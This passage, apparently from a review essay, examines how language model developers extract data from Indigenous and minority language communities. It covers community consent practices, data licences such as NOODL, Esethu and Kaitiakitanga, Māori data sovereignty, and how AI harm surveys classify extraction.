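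The most detailed of these studies, *It's how you do things that matters*, reports on 17 researchers who worked in or with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities in Australia. Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson interviewed each researcher for about an hour between October 2022 and June 2023. The interviewers started with people they knew had published on the subject and asked them to suggest others.

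All 17 interviewees stressed that a project must start from a community need, which outsiders can learn about only through long relationships. Many warned against arriving with a solution. They preferred to demonstrate existing tools and let people try them in their own language. Several wanted better ways to search old recordings. Some asked for work on Aboriginal sign languages and on Aboriginal English and Kriol, which many people use at clinics and schools. One interviewee called apps and websites "disposable" and advised storing the data in a format that would last.

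Most of the 17 participants were not Indigenous, and none came from a Torres Strait Islander community, so the study is better evidence of what experienced researchers have learned than of what speakers want. Liu's and Mager's groups did ask community members, but the teachers and activists among them probably care more about their language than their neighbours do. A survey of ordinary speakers, including those who have stopped using the language, would be useful.

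Cooper and his colleagues recommend working through a community's representative bodies, agreeing early about who will control the data, and sharing ownership of the results. They also want reviewers to judge how researchers dealt with a community, as well as the model's accuracy. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) adds that the make-up of the research team matters, because its members bring their own cultural assumptions to the design. These recommendations conflict with the usual career incentives in NLP, which reward methods that work on many languages at once. As a compromise, some interviewees suggested building a tool with one community and then letting other communities adapt its "digital shell" for themselves.

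Researchers building a synthetic voice for Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language, gave up about 86% of their audio after community members told them it would be inappropriate to use the voices of people who had died. *The Zeno’s Paradox of ‘Low-Resource’ Languages* quotes the team, which started with 24 hours of recordings and was left with 3.46, all from one speaker. More data is nearly always better in this field, so the decision is stronger evidence of a change in practice than any statement of principles.

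### Google's twelve recommendations

Researchers at technology companies have also made proposals. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) makes twelve recommendations for collecting data from language communities outside the Global North. Seven of its 15 authors worked at Google.

The first recommendation is to respect a community's decision about whether it needs a language model. The next four are to work with local people as partners, find out which technology they need, support the projects they already run, and involve them in tests for bias and safety. Before collecting data, researchers should consider the possible harms, find out who holds power locally, and allow for the different situations of people within one community. The collection should bring the community cultural and economic value. The remaining recommendations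 are to transfer the technology to people in the Global South, settle who owns the data and makes decisions about it, and spend enough time to represent the language accurately.

Although the paper comes from a company that wants to cover a thousand languages, Smart and colleagues defend a community's right to refuse to have its language digitised. They suggest that some communities may need affordable internet access or a font with the right characters more than the latest chatbot. They also point out that open-source data is not the same as community-owned data.

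But these recommendations are for researchers and don't commit Google to anything. They don't cover what should happen when a community refuses and a crawler has already copied its text. The recommendation to transfer technology could be the most expensive for a company, but it is too vague for anyone to tell when a company has complied. Smart and colleagues do mention a more concrete step, which is to assess how a project would affect the rights of a language's speakers before their data goes into training. They knew of nobody who had done this for language technology. Google could do such an assessment before it next adds a language to Translate, and publish the result.

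### The tours at Kabulwarnamyo

Bird wants a more basic change than any on these lists. He calls his approach Relational NLP, meaning language technology that helps people learn from each other and leaves understanding to them. His main example is the guided tours he recorded in Kunwinjku at Kabulwarnamyo.

The idea came from the residents' existing practice of showing visitors around to keep them safe and away from sacred sites. Bird asked his language teacher, a ranger named Kamarrang Stuart Guymala, to do the same for him. Guymala objected that Bird already knew the place, so Bird suggested they pretend. Afterwards they walked the route again with the roles reversed. Guymala pointed at things and asked what they were, and Bird recorded plain English answers on Guymala's phone, because Guymala wanted to be able to give the tour in standard Australian English.

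Bird recorded eight people, from their twenties to their sixties, and led the way himself so that every tour made the same 18 stops. The shortest tour took about six minutes and the longest more than 23. Bird pointed at plants and asked what they were, and he avoided questions that might expose a gap in someone's knowledge. At a grove of pandanus trees, guides talked about making baskets. Bird later repeated some of the recordings phrase by phrase while Guymala corrected him, which helped him hear syllables that speakers swallow in ordinary conversation.

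The recordings make sense only at Kabulwarnamyo because the guides are talking about what is in front of them. A newcomer standing at the water pump can see what "this one" means without a translation, but someone playing the recording in an office in California can't. The tours also leave a lot out on purpose, because Bird designed the collection to send people back to the speakers. Archives and training sets are usually meant to be complete enough to use without their speakers.

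The design gives less protection than it seems to. Bird transcribed everything, and an engineer could still train a model on the transcripts and audio without understanding the place. Bird and the community protect the collection by keeping it private and using it only there.

Bird calls the tours a turning point in his own learning, but he did not test whether other newcomers learned more from them than from an ordinary lesson. He admits that the work is neither reproducible nor scalable in the usual sense. He had been coming to Kabulwarnamyo since 2017, and few researchers will spend years in a settlement accessible only by light plane for five months of the year. But the method is simple enough that residents elsewhere could record tours on their own phones without waiting for a linguist.

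### Taking part without deciding

Many of these proposals rely on participation, but a project can include people without giving them any power over it. In 2022 Abeba Birhane and six colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, reviewed participatory AI and used Masakhane as one of their cases. They thought participation could give communities real influence, but warned that companies could co-opt it. Marie-Therese Png, who co-wrote *Decolonial AI*, similarly argued that year that people from the Global South may be present in international AI governance while others keep control of the agenda.

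Some of the proposed rules would allow a project to release data over a community's objections. In *The Generator-Eraser Paradox*, Zaghouani (2026) offers 12 guidelines for building dialect datasets with the help of language models. One is that communities should help decide a dataset's scope and the conditions for its release. To check this, he asks projects to document their consultations and include community representatives in governance. A project could do both and still outvote the representatives and release the data. A better check would be whether the representatives could have stopped the release.

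Participation can also amount to unpaid work. Marivate observes that developers often ask communities for intensive labelling but give them little recognition, money or influence over the resulting model. He adds that meaningful participation has proved hard to sustain on a large scale. This is a problem for the critics' proposals too, because giving speakers more power usually requires more meetings, and the few people qualified to attend have little time to spare.

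Consulting speakers can be useful even when they have no vote. If a Hausa speaker tells a company that its medical translations are wrong and the company fixes them, patients benefit. The company should call that testing or consultation, and not treat it as consent to use anyone's recordings. *Vavanagi* (2026) describes a platform that speakers of Hula in Papua New Guinea run themselves, and places projects on a scale from consultation to community governance. If every project team had to state where its project falls on such a scale, claims of "collaboration" would be easier to judge.

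People can also exercise power by not taking part. Before the tours, residents of Kabulwarnamyo had sometimes stayed away from Bird's activities, and he had to change his plans. Staying away works against a visitor who comes to record people, but it doesn't stop a web crawler from collecting their data.

To find out whether practice has changed, someone could draw random samples of papers on Indigenous languages from 2018 and 2026. For each paper, they would record who gave permission, what the community asked for, whether its wishes changed the plan, how much of the budget it controlled, and whether it can still withdraw the data. They would also have to ask the community the same questions, because the Algonquian dictionary's editors would have described that "collaboration" very differently from the team that announced it. A few years later, they could check whether anyone was using the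 tool.

The best sign of change would be researchers accepting refusals from communities. The Kanien'kéha team gave up most of its audio, and the European linguists left Algonquian languages out of their study. If communities really can say no, such cases should be fairly common. Many will go unpublished, because abandoned projects seldom lead to papers. Archives and language councils could keep a better record by logging each request, their answer, and any copying they discover later.

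## Can licences and community control prevent extraction?

A community that will share its language data only on certain terms usually writes them into a licence, which lets anyone who meets them use the data without asking permission each time. Most researchers who publish language data use open licences, which let almost anybody reuse it. Several African and Māori groups now argue that these licences make extraction easier and have written their own.

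### Who gains from open data

Creative Commons, an American non-profit organisation, wrote the best-known open licences. Under CC BY, anyone may copy, change and sell the material if they credit its makers. The Creative Commons tool CC0 allows the same uses without requiring credit. Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing*, reports that the funders of African datasets typically insist on CC0.

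In *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, Okorie and Omino (2025) tell a story drawn from their conversations with African researchers. Four friends and their collaborators spend months building text data for 20 African languages, and their funder releases it under CC0. A global technology company quickly turns the data into a translation product that local schools and start-ups can't afford. The story shows how this harm could happen, but Okorie and Omino don't name a real company that did this.

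The company in the story wins partly because it can move faster. A researcher in Nairobi and a multinational get the same permission, but the multinational already has the chips and engineers. It can have a product on sale while the researcher is still applying for the next grant.

Okorie and Omino take their principle from a 2022 judgment of South Africa's Constitutional Court. The court held that copyright law could not treat blind readers like everybody else, because they need copies in accessible formats and having to ask permission for each one burdens them far more. Identical rules can be unfair to people in different positions, which is a good reason to ask more of Google than of a Kenyan university. The principle doesn't settle where to draw the line between the two groups.

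Some advocates of openness objected that a licence with different terms for different users would restrict access to a shared resource. But without such a licence, data may not be released at all. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a language spoken in Namibia, with English translations. The team never released them because it could not find a licence that would benefit the people who had made them.

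### FAIR, OCAP and CARE

Researchers often cite the FAIR principles of 2016 in favour of openness. Under these principles, data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, with features such as permanent identifiers, good descriptions and standard file formats. But Brown, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* that FAIR data need not be open. The conditions of access only have to be clear. An archive that lists its recordings publicly but requires a tribe's approval to hear them can be FAIR. The principles don't specify who should set the conditions.

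OCAP does. First Nations in Canada have asserted these principles since 1998. Suppose a university keeps recordings of Cree elders on its server:

- **Ownership** means that the community owns the information collectively, much as a person owns personal information.
- **Control** means that the community has authority at every stage, from the design of the project to what happens to the recordings afterwards.
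- **Access** means that community members can get the recordings wherever they are, and that the community decides who else can.
- **Possession** means physical custody of the files.

Of ownership, control, access and possession, only possession doesn't rely on someone else keeping a promise. The university could grant the other three and keep the only copy of the data. If the relationship then broke down, the community would depend on the university's goodwill or on a court.

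The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles in 2019 to complement the FAIR principles. Collective benefit would mean that the community benefits from the Cree recordings, for example through lessons for its school. Authority to control largely overlaps with OCAP. Responsibility requires the researchers to show how their work supports the community, and to help train its members and strengthen its language. Ethics means judging harms and benefits, including those of later uses, by the community's own values, so the files should include a record of where they came from and what the elders agreed to.

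OCAP and CARE bind a researcher only if a funder or an ethics committee adopts them or a contract includes them, because neither is a law. They also work only if somebody knows the data exists. Brown and colleagues write that New Zealand's universities have no means of tracking the Māori research data they hold. A tribe can't exercise authority over recordings that nobody can find, so a catalogue is needed more urgently than another statement of principles.

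### Three licences compared

Te Hiku Media, the Māori radio station, named its licence after *kaitiakitanga*, which roughly means guardianship. In *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), the station describes itself as the guardian rather than the owner of its recordings, with obligations to the speakers and their families. It has written versions of the licence for several of its tools. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) reports that outsiders must sign a binding agreement before connecting software to the station's speech tools.

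Lawyers at two African universities, Okorie in Pretoria and Omino in Nairobi, led the work on the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL). It launched in Senegal in September 2024, according to *About NOODL*, a page from Omino's research centre, CIPIT. Mozilla and Meta helped fund the project. NOODL gives easier terms to users in "developing" countries, meaning any the World Bank does not class as high-income.

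The South African company Lelapa AI and its partners then adapted the idea for the Esethu licence, which separates African businesses from all others.

| | Kaitiakitanga | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the data or tools | Those who sign an agreement with Te Hiku | Anyone, but users in high-income countries must provide a benefit first | Anyone for research; businesses need a separate agreement |
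| Main conditions | No surveillance, tracking, mining of Māori data or building of Māori text collections | Credit the makers; share changes under the same licence | Credit the makers; share changes under the same licence |
| Who decides | Te Hiku | The dataset's provider, who names the benefit | The project's data partner |
| Where the money goes | No set fee; benefits should flow back to the community | To the provider, as money, computing time or joint work | Into new datasets in isiXhosa or other African languages |
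| Who has used it | Te Hiku; a New Zealand government lab | One Dholuo speech dataset | One isiXhosa speech dataset |

Te Hiku restricts how people use its tools, while the African licences mostly determine who pays. A Kenyan police contractor could not use Te Hiku's speech recogniser to monitor calls. But none of the NOODL terms listed in CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* would stop the contractor from using Dholuo recordings for that purpose, and it would pay nothing.

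Te Hiku's terms also differ between its tools. Under the *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, people who send audio for processing remain the guardians of that audio. When people record themselves on the station's pronunciation app, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of the recordings and may use them to improve its models. The app's terms resemble an ordinary company's terms of service, except that Te Hiku promises to use the recordings only in line with Māori values and to support the language.

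NOODL's line between countries produces some odd results. Te Hiku would have to provide a benefit to use a NOODL dataset because New Zealand is a rich country, but Alibaba would not, because China was still below the World Bank's high-income line when Tarkowski wrote in April 2026. If China crosses that line, existing users would have five years to comply before they become liable, according to CIPIT, and several generations of models could appear in that time. Lelapa had argued for a line between Africa and everywhere else, which would require a benefit from Alibaba but also from a small company in Bolivia.

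The licence's terms for local businesses are unclear too. Okorie and Omino write that users in Africa and other developing countries may sell what they make only outside those countries, and CIPIT's summary gives the same reading. Tarkowski, however, finds no general restriction on commercial use. If the first reading is right, a start-up in Kisumu couldn't sell a Dholuo app to Dholuo speakers in Kenya, which would hurt the kind of business the licence should help.

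Esethu is more precise. Under its terms, a business counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere and its largest shareholding is African. All proceeds must go into making more data. The eight speakers who recorded the first ten hours of isiXhosa were paid once and get no share of later sales, though those sales should create paid work for other speakers.

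Rajab and colleagues project that this reinvestment could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year, but their stated assumptions don't support that. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1% of the cost of creating the dataset and grows by 20% each quarter. Over twelve months, this adds up to about 16% of the original cost, which would pay for fewer than two more hours at the same cost per hour. The model is still a reasonable way to spend income, but it is unlikely to replace grants soon.

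Both African licences also give the power to the dataset's publisher, who may not represent the speakers. The consortium that held the copyright to Lakota elders' recordings could have used a licence like NOODL and collected the benefits itself. NOODL is meant to let communities help set the benefit, but Tarkowski notes that the licence doesn't require their involvement.

### A Dholuo dataset, from request to remedy

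The first dataset released under NOODL is DhoNam, a collection of speech in Dholuo, which about five million people speak in Kenya. Lilian Wanzare of Maseno University led the work. In workshops, the people who had helped create the dataset designed rules for sharing it and chose its licence.

Suppose a company in Texas wants to use DhoNam for a voice assistant. Because the company is in a high-income country, it has to contact the Maseno team and provide a benefit before it uses the data. The contributors might ask for money, time on the company's computers or a joint project. NOODL comes with a "split sheet" on which a team records what each person did and what percentage they should get, so Maseno would know how to divide any payment.

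The two sides would then need a contract, because NOODL leaves the details open. A careful contract would limit use of the recordings to the voice assistant, bar the company from sharing them, and let Maseno inspect the company's training records. It would also specify what happens to the model if the company breaks the terms. Few language projects can afford a lawyer to negotiate such a contract.

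The company then trains its model. The finished model contains no audio files, but the company still has its copy of DhoNam. A year later, an engineer who has never heard of the contract adds that copy to the training data for a call-monitoring product.

Maseno would probably never find out unless an employee told somebody. Okorie and Omino acknowledge that owners may be unable to trace people who break the terms of a public dataset. One partial defence is to include a few recordings of odd, invented sentences. If a company's product transcribed those much better than similar new sentences, Maseno would have some evidence that the company had trained it on the dataset.

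If Maseno did find out, the company's rights under NOODL would end automatically, but the company could get them back by correcting the breach within 30 days. Otherwise Maseno could sue, but it would have to show what it had lost, which is hard for data it gives away to most of the world. In the United States, copyright owners can claim fixed damages without proving a loss, but generally only if they registered the work before the infringement began. Registration is cheap compared with a lawsuit, so African and Indigenous projects that expect American users should consider it.

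### When the law doesn't require permission

A copyright licence restricts only people who need permission to use the work. In June 2025 two federal judges in California accepted, in separate cases about books, that training a language model was fair use, which needs no licence. One of them, Vince Chhabria, stressed that the plaintiffs in his case had argued it badly and that others might win. If the more permissive view prevails, an American company that finds DhoNam on the open web could ignore NOODL's terms on training, unless it had signed a contract that bound it to them.

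European law also weakens some contracts. Under a 2019 EU directive, research organisations may mine text and data that they can lawfully access, and contract terms that forbid this are unenforceable. The European linguists who accepted an Algonquian group's refusal may therefore have been legally free to ignore it. Commercial developers have less freedom because owners can reserve their rights against them, but the owners then have to detect any copying.

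Copyright also fits community ownership badly. It belongs to identifiable authors or to whoever made a recording, and it expires. A creation story that a people has told for centuries has no author a court would recognise, so the rights in a 1960s tape of it may belong to a visiting linguist. Privacy law doesn't solve this problem, because it mostly protects individuals. Kukutai points out that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act recognises no collective right to privacy. Yet the Treaty of Waitangi upholds Māori authority over their treasures, and New Zealand law recognises the Māori language as one of them.

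Some communities attach labels to their material instead. The Passamaquoddy, a people of north-eastern North America, have labelled 1890 wax cylinder recordings in the Library of Congress with their own conditions for use. The labels have no legal force, as Kukutai acknowledges. They help librarians who want to follow the community's conditions, but they have no effect on a crawler unless it is programmed to check for them.

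Okorie and Omino conclude that governments should set a standard for how all AI developers use other people's datasets. Such a standard would do more than another licence. For example, if it required developers to list the datasets they train on, the Maseno team could check whether DhoNam was among them.

The groups with the most control have mostly kept their data off the open web. Te Hiku lets people use its tools without giving them the archive, so it relies much less on detecting breaches. This takes staff time. *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* explains that the station prioritises requests from Indigenous communities and those who support them, so other people may have to wait.

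Too much caution could also leave useful material unused. Marivate discusses Ife Adebara's phrase "language data flaring", which compares neglected African archives to the natural gas that oil companies burn off as waste. He supports community governance but warns that it takes time and trust, which limits how quickly a project can grow. Delay is acceptable for a collection of secret songs, but delaying a Hausa medical word list could leave patients with worse translations.

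### Getting data back out of a model

Removing a recording's effect on a trained model is much harder than deleting the file. Each recording slightly changes millions or billions of the model's internal numbers, and later recordings change them again, so no one can pick out the part that came from one speaker. The only certain method is to retrain the model without the data. For Whisper, removing the Māori recordings would mean repeating the training on the other 99.8% of the audio.

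Developers can plan ahead so that removing a community's recordings from a trained system takes less computation. They can divide the training data into, say, 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine the answers. If the recordings are all in one part, only the model trained on that part needs retraining. But each model learns from much less data, which makes the method unattractive for large language models.

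Researchers have also tried to make finished models "unlearn" material by training them not to reproduce it, but the effect can be fragile. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models treated with several of these methods kept about 21% of the knowledge the methods were meant to remove. Compressing the models, a routine way to reduce the computing resources they need, raised this to about 83%.

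Courts and regulators can also intervene. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. However, the commission was acting for deceived consumers, and no Indigenous group has won a similar order over language data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books and to destroy the pirated files, but the settlement didn't require it to destroy any models. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, such as Whisper.

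Speech technology offers a more practical approach. Meta's speech recogniser for more than 1,000 languages combines a large shared model with a small set of extra numbers for each language, called an adapter. Rajab and colleagues trained an adapter on their isiXhosa data, which reduced the share of wrong words from 35.6% to 31%. A community could keep such an adapter on its own server and charge companies to use it. If a company broke the terms, the community could end its access without retraining anything. The shared model would still contain whatever it had learned from earlier data, which in this case includes Meta's disputed Bible recordings.

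### Commons and benefit funds

Some organisations want communities to share data through a data commons, under rules that the community sets and manages, instead of relying on individual licences. On 22 September 2026, UNESCO, Microsoft and the research group The GovLab met Indigenous leaders and others in New York to discuss this. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), UNESCO published the meeting's conclusions on 21 October, and they call for Indigenous peoples to make decisions from the earliest stages of design.

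The practical result so far is small. The GovLab is running a six-month programme of online training and mentoring for five or six Indigenous-led projects. AIthropology Lab stresses that none of this is binding, and that a technology company helped convene a discussion about the terms on which companies like it may use data. Most communities would benefit more from a commitment by Microsoft not to train on their archives without their agreement than from a place on the programme.

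Biodiversity law offers a tougher precedent, and *Preventing AI Extractivism* (2026) argues for combining its benefit-sharing rules with Indigenous data justice. Under the Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 international agreement, a country can require a company to get consent and agree on a share of the benefits before it takes a plant for its genes. The protocol also covers traditional knowledge about genetic resources. Under similar rules for language data, a language community would agree on terms before a company collected its recordings.

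Biologists have already run into the problem that scraping causes for language data. Once someone uploads a plant's DNA sequence to a public database, a company can use it without needing the plant itself, and often nobody can trace which sequence led to which product. In 2024 governments agreed on the Cali Fund, which avoids the need to trace sequences. Large companies in industries that benefit from genetic data should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue into the fund, regardless of which sequences they used. At least half of the money should go to the needs of Indigenous peoples and local communities.

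A language fund modelled on the Cali Fund would not require proof that a particular Yoruba article had been used to train a particular model. At the Cali Fund's rate of 0.1% of revenue, an AI company with $20 billion in revenue would pay $20 million a year. The fund's members would still have to agree on how to divide the money. Sharing it by number of speakers would send most of it to the largest languages, while equal shares would give a language with 300 speakers as much as Hausa. Payments into the Cali Fund are also voluntary, and a company could easily treat a payment as permission to take whatever it likes. A language fund should therefore compensate people for text that companies have already scraped, and leave communities free to refuse access to private archives.

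### Māori servers and "sovereign AI"

Māori organisations have gone furthest in taking possession of their data. In June 2026 Te Kāhui Raraunga, a trust that works for tribal leaders, introduced a storage network called Te Pā Tūwatawata. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) describes it as entirely independent of government sites. The network has seven locations and room for 11 petabytes, according to NBR's *Māori data finds its fortress*. That is enough for tens of millions of hours of speech, so storage is unlikely to limit how Māori use their recordings.

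Some also want to recover data that others already hold. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports that the technologist Amber Craig and others at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place, are working out how to recover data about their land and water and host it on that land. Such control has practical uses. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Kukutai writes, tribes used a data platform run by Te Kāhui Raraunga to see where Māori vaccination rates were low and send their outreach teams there.

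Besides storage, training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, most of which come from the American company NVIDIA. In response to demand for independence, technology companies now sell "sovereign" data centres, cloud services and language models to governments and communities. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, warn that this lets the sellers decide what sovereignty means. In 2024, NVIDIA showed investors a world map of its sovereign AI projects, and what it calls "AI factories" run on its own chips.

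Yew and colleagues compare these deals to the concessions under which American and British companies ran the oil industry in Middle Eastern countries in the twentieth century. The comparison is imperfect, as they acknowledge, because an oil company bought access to a resource while an AI company claims to be supplying one. A government that buys a data centre also owns something useful and can keep its citizens' records inside the country. But it may still depend on the seller for repairs, software updates and the next generation of chips.

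A tribe or language council may gain more independence from a modest speech recogniser that its own staff can maintain than from a share in a national supercomputer. Before signing a contract for a "sovereign" system, it should find out whether the system would keep working if the vendor left, and whether the vendor may train other models on the data inside it.

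## Where does extraction fit in surveys of language model harms?

Licences and contracts deal with extraction one dataset at a time. For a general view of what can go wrong with language models, developers, testers and governments use surveys that list known harms by type. A company is more likely to test for a harm that appears in one of these surveys. Few of the best-known surveys have an entry for taking a community's language data without its agreement, although several have entries that cover part of it.

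### Production harms and output harms

A harm is a production harm, rather than an output harm, if it would remain even if the developer deleted the finished model before anyone used it. Sama's labellers would still have read the descriptions of abuse, so theirs is a production harm. Imitating an elder's voice with the model is an output harm because someone has to use the model to do it.

Extraction is hard to classify as a harm of either production or outputs. A community loses its say over recordings during production, when a company copies them. It misses out on a share of the benefit only later, when the product earns money, and would do so even if every output were flawless.

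The test also distinguishes harming people from wronging them. If the company deleted the model and its copy of the recordings, the community might be no worse off, but the company would still have ignored the community's right to decide. Similarly, English law lets a landowner sue someone who crosses a field without permission, even if the walker damages nothing. A survey that lists only harms will tend to leave out such wrongs.

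### How the early surveys drew their boundaries

Early discussion of language model harms included how the models were made. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that developers were training models on more text than anyone could examine, and that this text favoured people who were already dominant. The pages used to train GPT-2 came from links on Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Another dataset left out every page containing any of about 400 banned words, most of them sexual. This probably removed many pages written by and for gay and transgender people.

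Bender and colleagues also asked whether the environmental harm from training is shared fairly. One experiment they cite, which included a compute-intensive automated search for the best design, emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. Google researchers later argued that the estimate was far too high, but the question of fairness doesn't depend on the exact figure. Rising seas threaten the Maldives, and floods had recently hit 800,000 people in Sudan. Bender and colleagues asked whether these people should suffer the environmental effects of English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

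They proposed collecting only as much data as a project could afford to document. They also wanted developers to seek out communities with little presence online, and took inspiration from efforts to decolonise education through oral histories. That advice should include a requirement to get the community's permission, because a well-meaning developer could easily copy oral histories from an archive without asking. Documentation would let the community discover the copying, but it wouldn't replace permission.

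Later in 2021, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, a large group based mainly at DeepMind, produced a more systematic list. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* describes 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxicity, leaks of private or dangerous information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from conversation with chatbots, and a broad area covering automation, unequal access and the environment. They limit the list to risks from operating a model and set aside risks from training, giving annotators' working conditions and the hardware supply chain as examples.

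Weidinger and colleagues set this boundary deliberately, and they knew the colonial critique well. Their group included William Isaac, who co-wrote *Decolonial AI*, and Abeba Birhane. They come closest to extraction when they discuss bias. They warn that checking a model for stereotypes may require more data from minorities, which can burden these groups or reduce their privacy. They therefore say developers should engage these groups on fair terms.

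A revised version appeared in 2022 with the same six areas under slightly different names. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large database of risks drawn from earlier lists, used that version as its starting framework. Its compilers chose it partly because the papers in the series were among the most cited they had found. A boundary that suited one report can therefore influence many later ones. But the compilers later revised the framework, and their final version has a category for concentrated power and unfairly distributed benefits, which could cover a complaint about who profits from Māori recordings.

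Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) cast a wider net in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*. They reviewed 172 papers and frameworks and sorted the harms into five types, which the table applies to language technology:

| Type of harm | Meaning | Language example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system portrays a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, or ignores it | A chatbot gives characters with African names lives of poverty |
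| Allocative | A system's decisions deny a group money or opportunities | Dialect software casts doubt on a truthful asylum seeker |
| Quality-of-service | A system works worse for some groups | Speech recognisers get 35% of Black speakers' words wrong, and 19% of white speakers' |
| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or their safety, privacy or control over their lives | A stalker uses a copied voice |
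| Social-system | A system damages culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Machine-translated errors fill a small language's Wikipedia |

Shelby and colleagues define harm as the result of a system's "deployment and operation", which should exclude production, but they also list harms that arise from production. They include collecting data without explicit and informed consent under privacy, the loss of cultural property under culture, and unethical data collection, as a form of labour exploitation, under the economy. Of the general surveys, theirs comes closest to recording extraction, although it splits extraction across these three categories.

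### What the 2026 surveys cover

The best-known survey of AI risks, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), has narrowed its focus to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most advanced capabilities. More than 100 experts contributed to it. Its eight chapters on risk cover criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, labour markets and human autonomy. None of them is about how developers obtain their data.

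The 2025 edition did discuss bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues explain that they dropped these subjects to focus on the frontier, and refer to a separate United Nations panel that considers broader concerns. Shalaleh Rismani, one of the core writers, had also worked on Shelby's survey, so the omission probably reflects a choice of scope rather than a lack of awareness.

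The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led that report, also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members include Vukosi Marivate. The panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers language in much more detail. The panel finds that AI development covers only a small fraction of the world's languages. It estimates that over 1,000 languages now have the social, digital and data foundations they need for meaningful inclusion, and recommends investment, public datasets and better tests. It also warns of linguistic erasure, treats constant data collection as a challenge to the right to privacy, and notes that private firms make many of the decisions about training data.

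These findings contain much of the extraction argument, but the main finding on language treats the problem as a shortage of data. A company could respond by scraping more Igbo text and releasing a better Igbo model, whether or not Igbo writers had agreed. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026), so the panel has time to set out the terms on which developers should collect the data.

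The panel also tends to compare countries, reporting, for example, that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, complains in its *Statement on the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel* that such comparisons hide the division between the companies that own AI and everyone else. The complaint is reasonable, since the panel found that 91% of notable models in 2025 came from private firms. But comparing owners can hide communities as easily as comparing countries can, since states, as well as companies, can take a minority's recordings.

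Other recent reviews start from rights, with mixed results. In *Culturally-Grounded Governance for Multilingual Language Models*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) set out to treat harm to language communities as a question of rights and accountability. But their section on data, headed "Data Quality", is mostly about having too little data. They describe how models do badly in Kazakh because the models were trained on little Kazakh text, then suggest remedies such as artificial training text. These remedies could improve a Kazakh chatbot without giving Kazakh speakers any more control.

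*Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI* (2026) compares government and company projects in several regions by how they handle extraction, community consent, cultural representation and ownership. At a United Nations discussion of AI, a speaker named the extraction of Indigenous peoples' data without free, prior and informed consent as a harm. People give such consent voluntarily, before the work starts and knowing what it involves. People who begin with Indigenous rights can therefore easily find a category for extraction. Extraction is harder to place in general surveys, which reach more of the engineers who build language models.

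### One speech model under five schemes

Suppose a community of 3,000 speakers keeps 200 hours of elders' stories on a school website. A company copies the recordings without asking, uses them to train a model that can transcribe the language and read text aloud, and releases the model for anyone to download. The model works well for older speakers and badly for younger ones, whose speech has changed. Nobody has yet used the model to hurt anyone.

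The table shows where this example would fit. Bender's and Weidinger's groups wrote mainly about text models, so applying their work to speech extends it a little beyond its main subject.

| Survey | Where the example fits | What those headings leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and colleagues | Training data that nobody has documented; too little speech from younger people | The lack of permission, if the company documents its sources |
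| Weidinger and colleagues | Worse performance for younger speakers; possible leaks of private details from the stories; possible surveillance | The copying, which took place before the model was in operation |
| Shelby and colleagues | Data collection without consent; loss of cultural property; unethical data collection; worse service for younger speakers | The connection between these harms, which is that the community had no say |
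| Bengio and colleagues | Possible scams with an imitated voice | The copying, the poor service and the division of any profits |
| United Nations panel | An underserved language gets a model; data collection threatens privacy | Whether the community wanted the model |

A reader of either survey could not tell a fair project from an extractive one. If the company had asked the community, paid for the recordings and agreed to share its income, the entries under Weidinger and colleagues' scheme would be the same, because younger speakers would still get worse service and the model could still leak details from the stories. The possible voice scams in Bengio and colleagues' report would also remain.

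Shelby and colleagues' scheme reflects the difference, but it divides the complaint among people with different jobs. A privacy officer might find that each elder had signed a form, or remove the names from the files, and consider the matter closed. A lawyer might find no copyright notice on the website. An engineer could fix the poor service by adding recordings of teenagers, perhaps copied from the same website. Each could do the work competently without anyone asking the community whether it wanted the model.

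Someone using the UN panel's headings could even count the example as progress, since one more language would have a working model. That view has some merit, because some speakers might find the model very useful. The survey would need to record the gain in coverage and the loss of control separately, so that one doesn't cancel out the other.

### Why a finished model is a poor place to start

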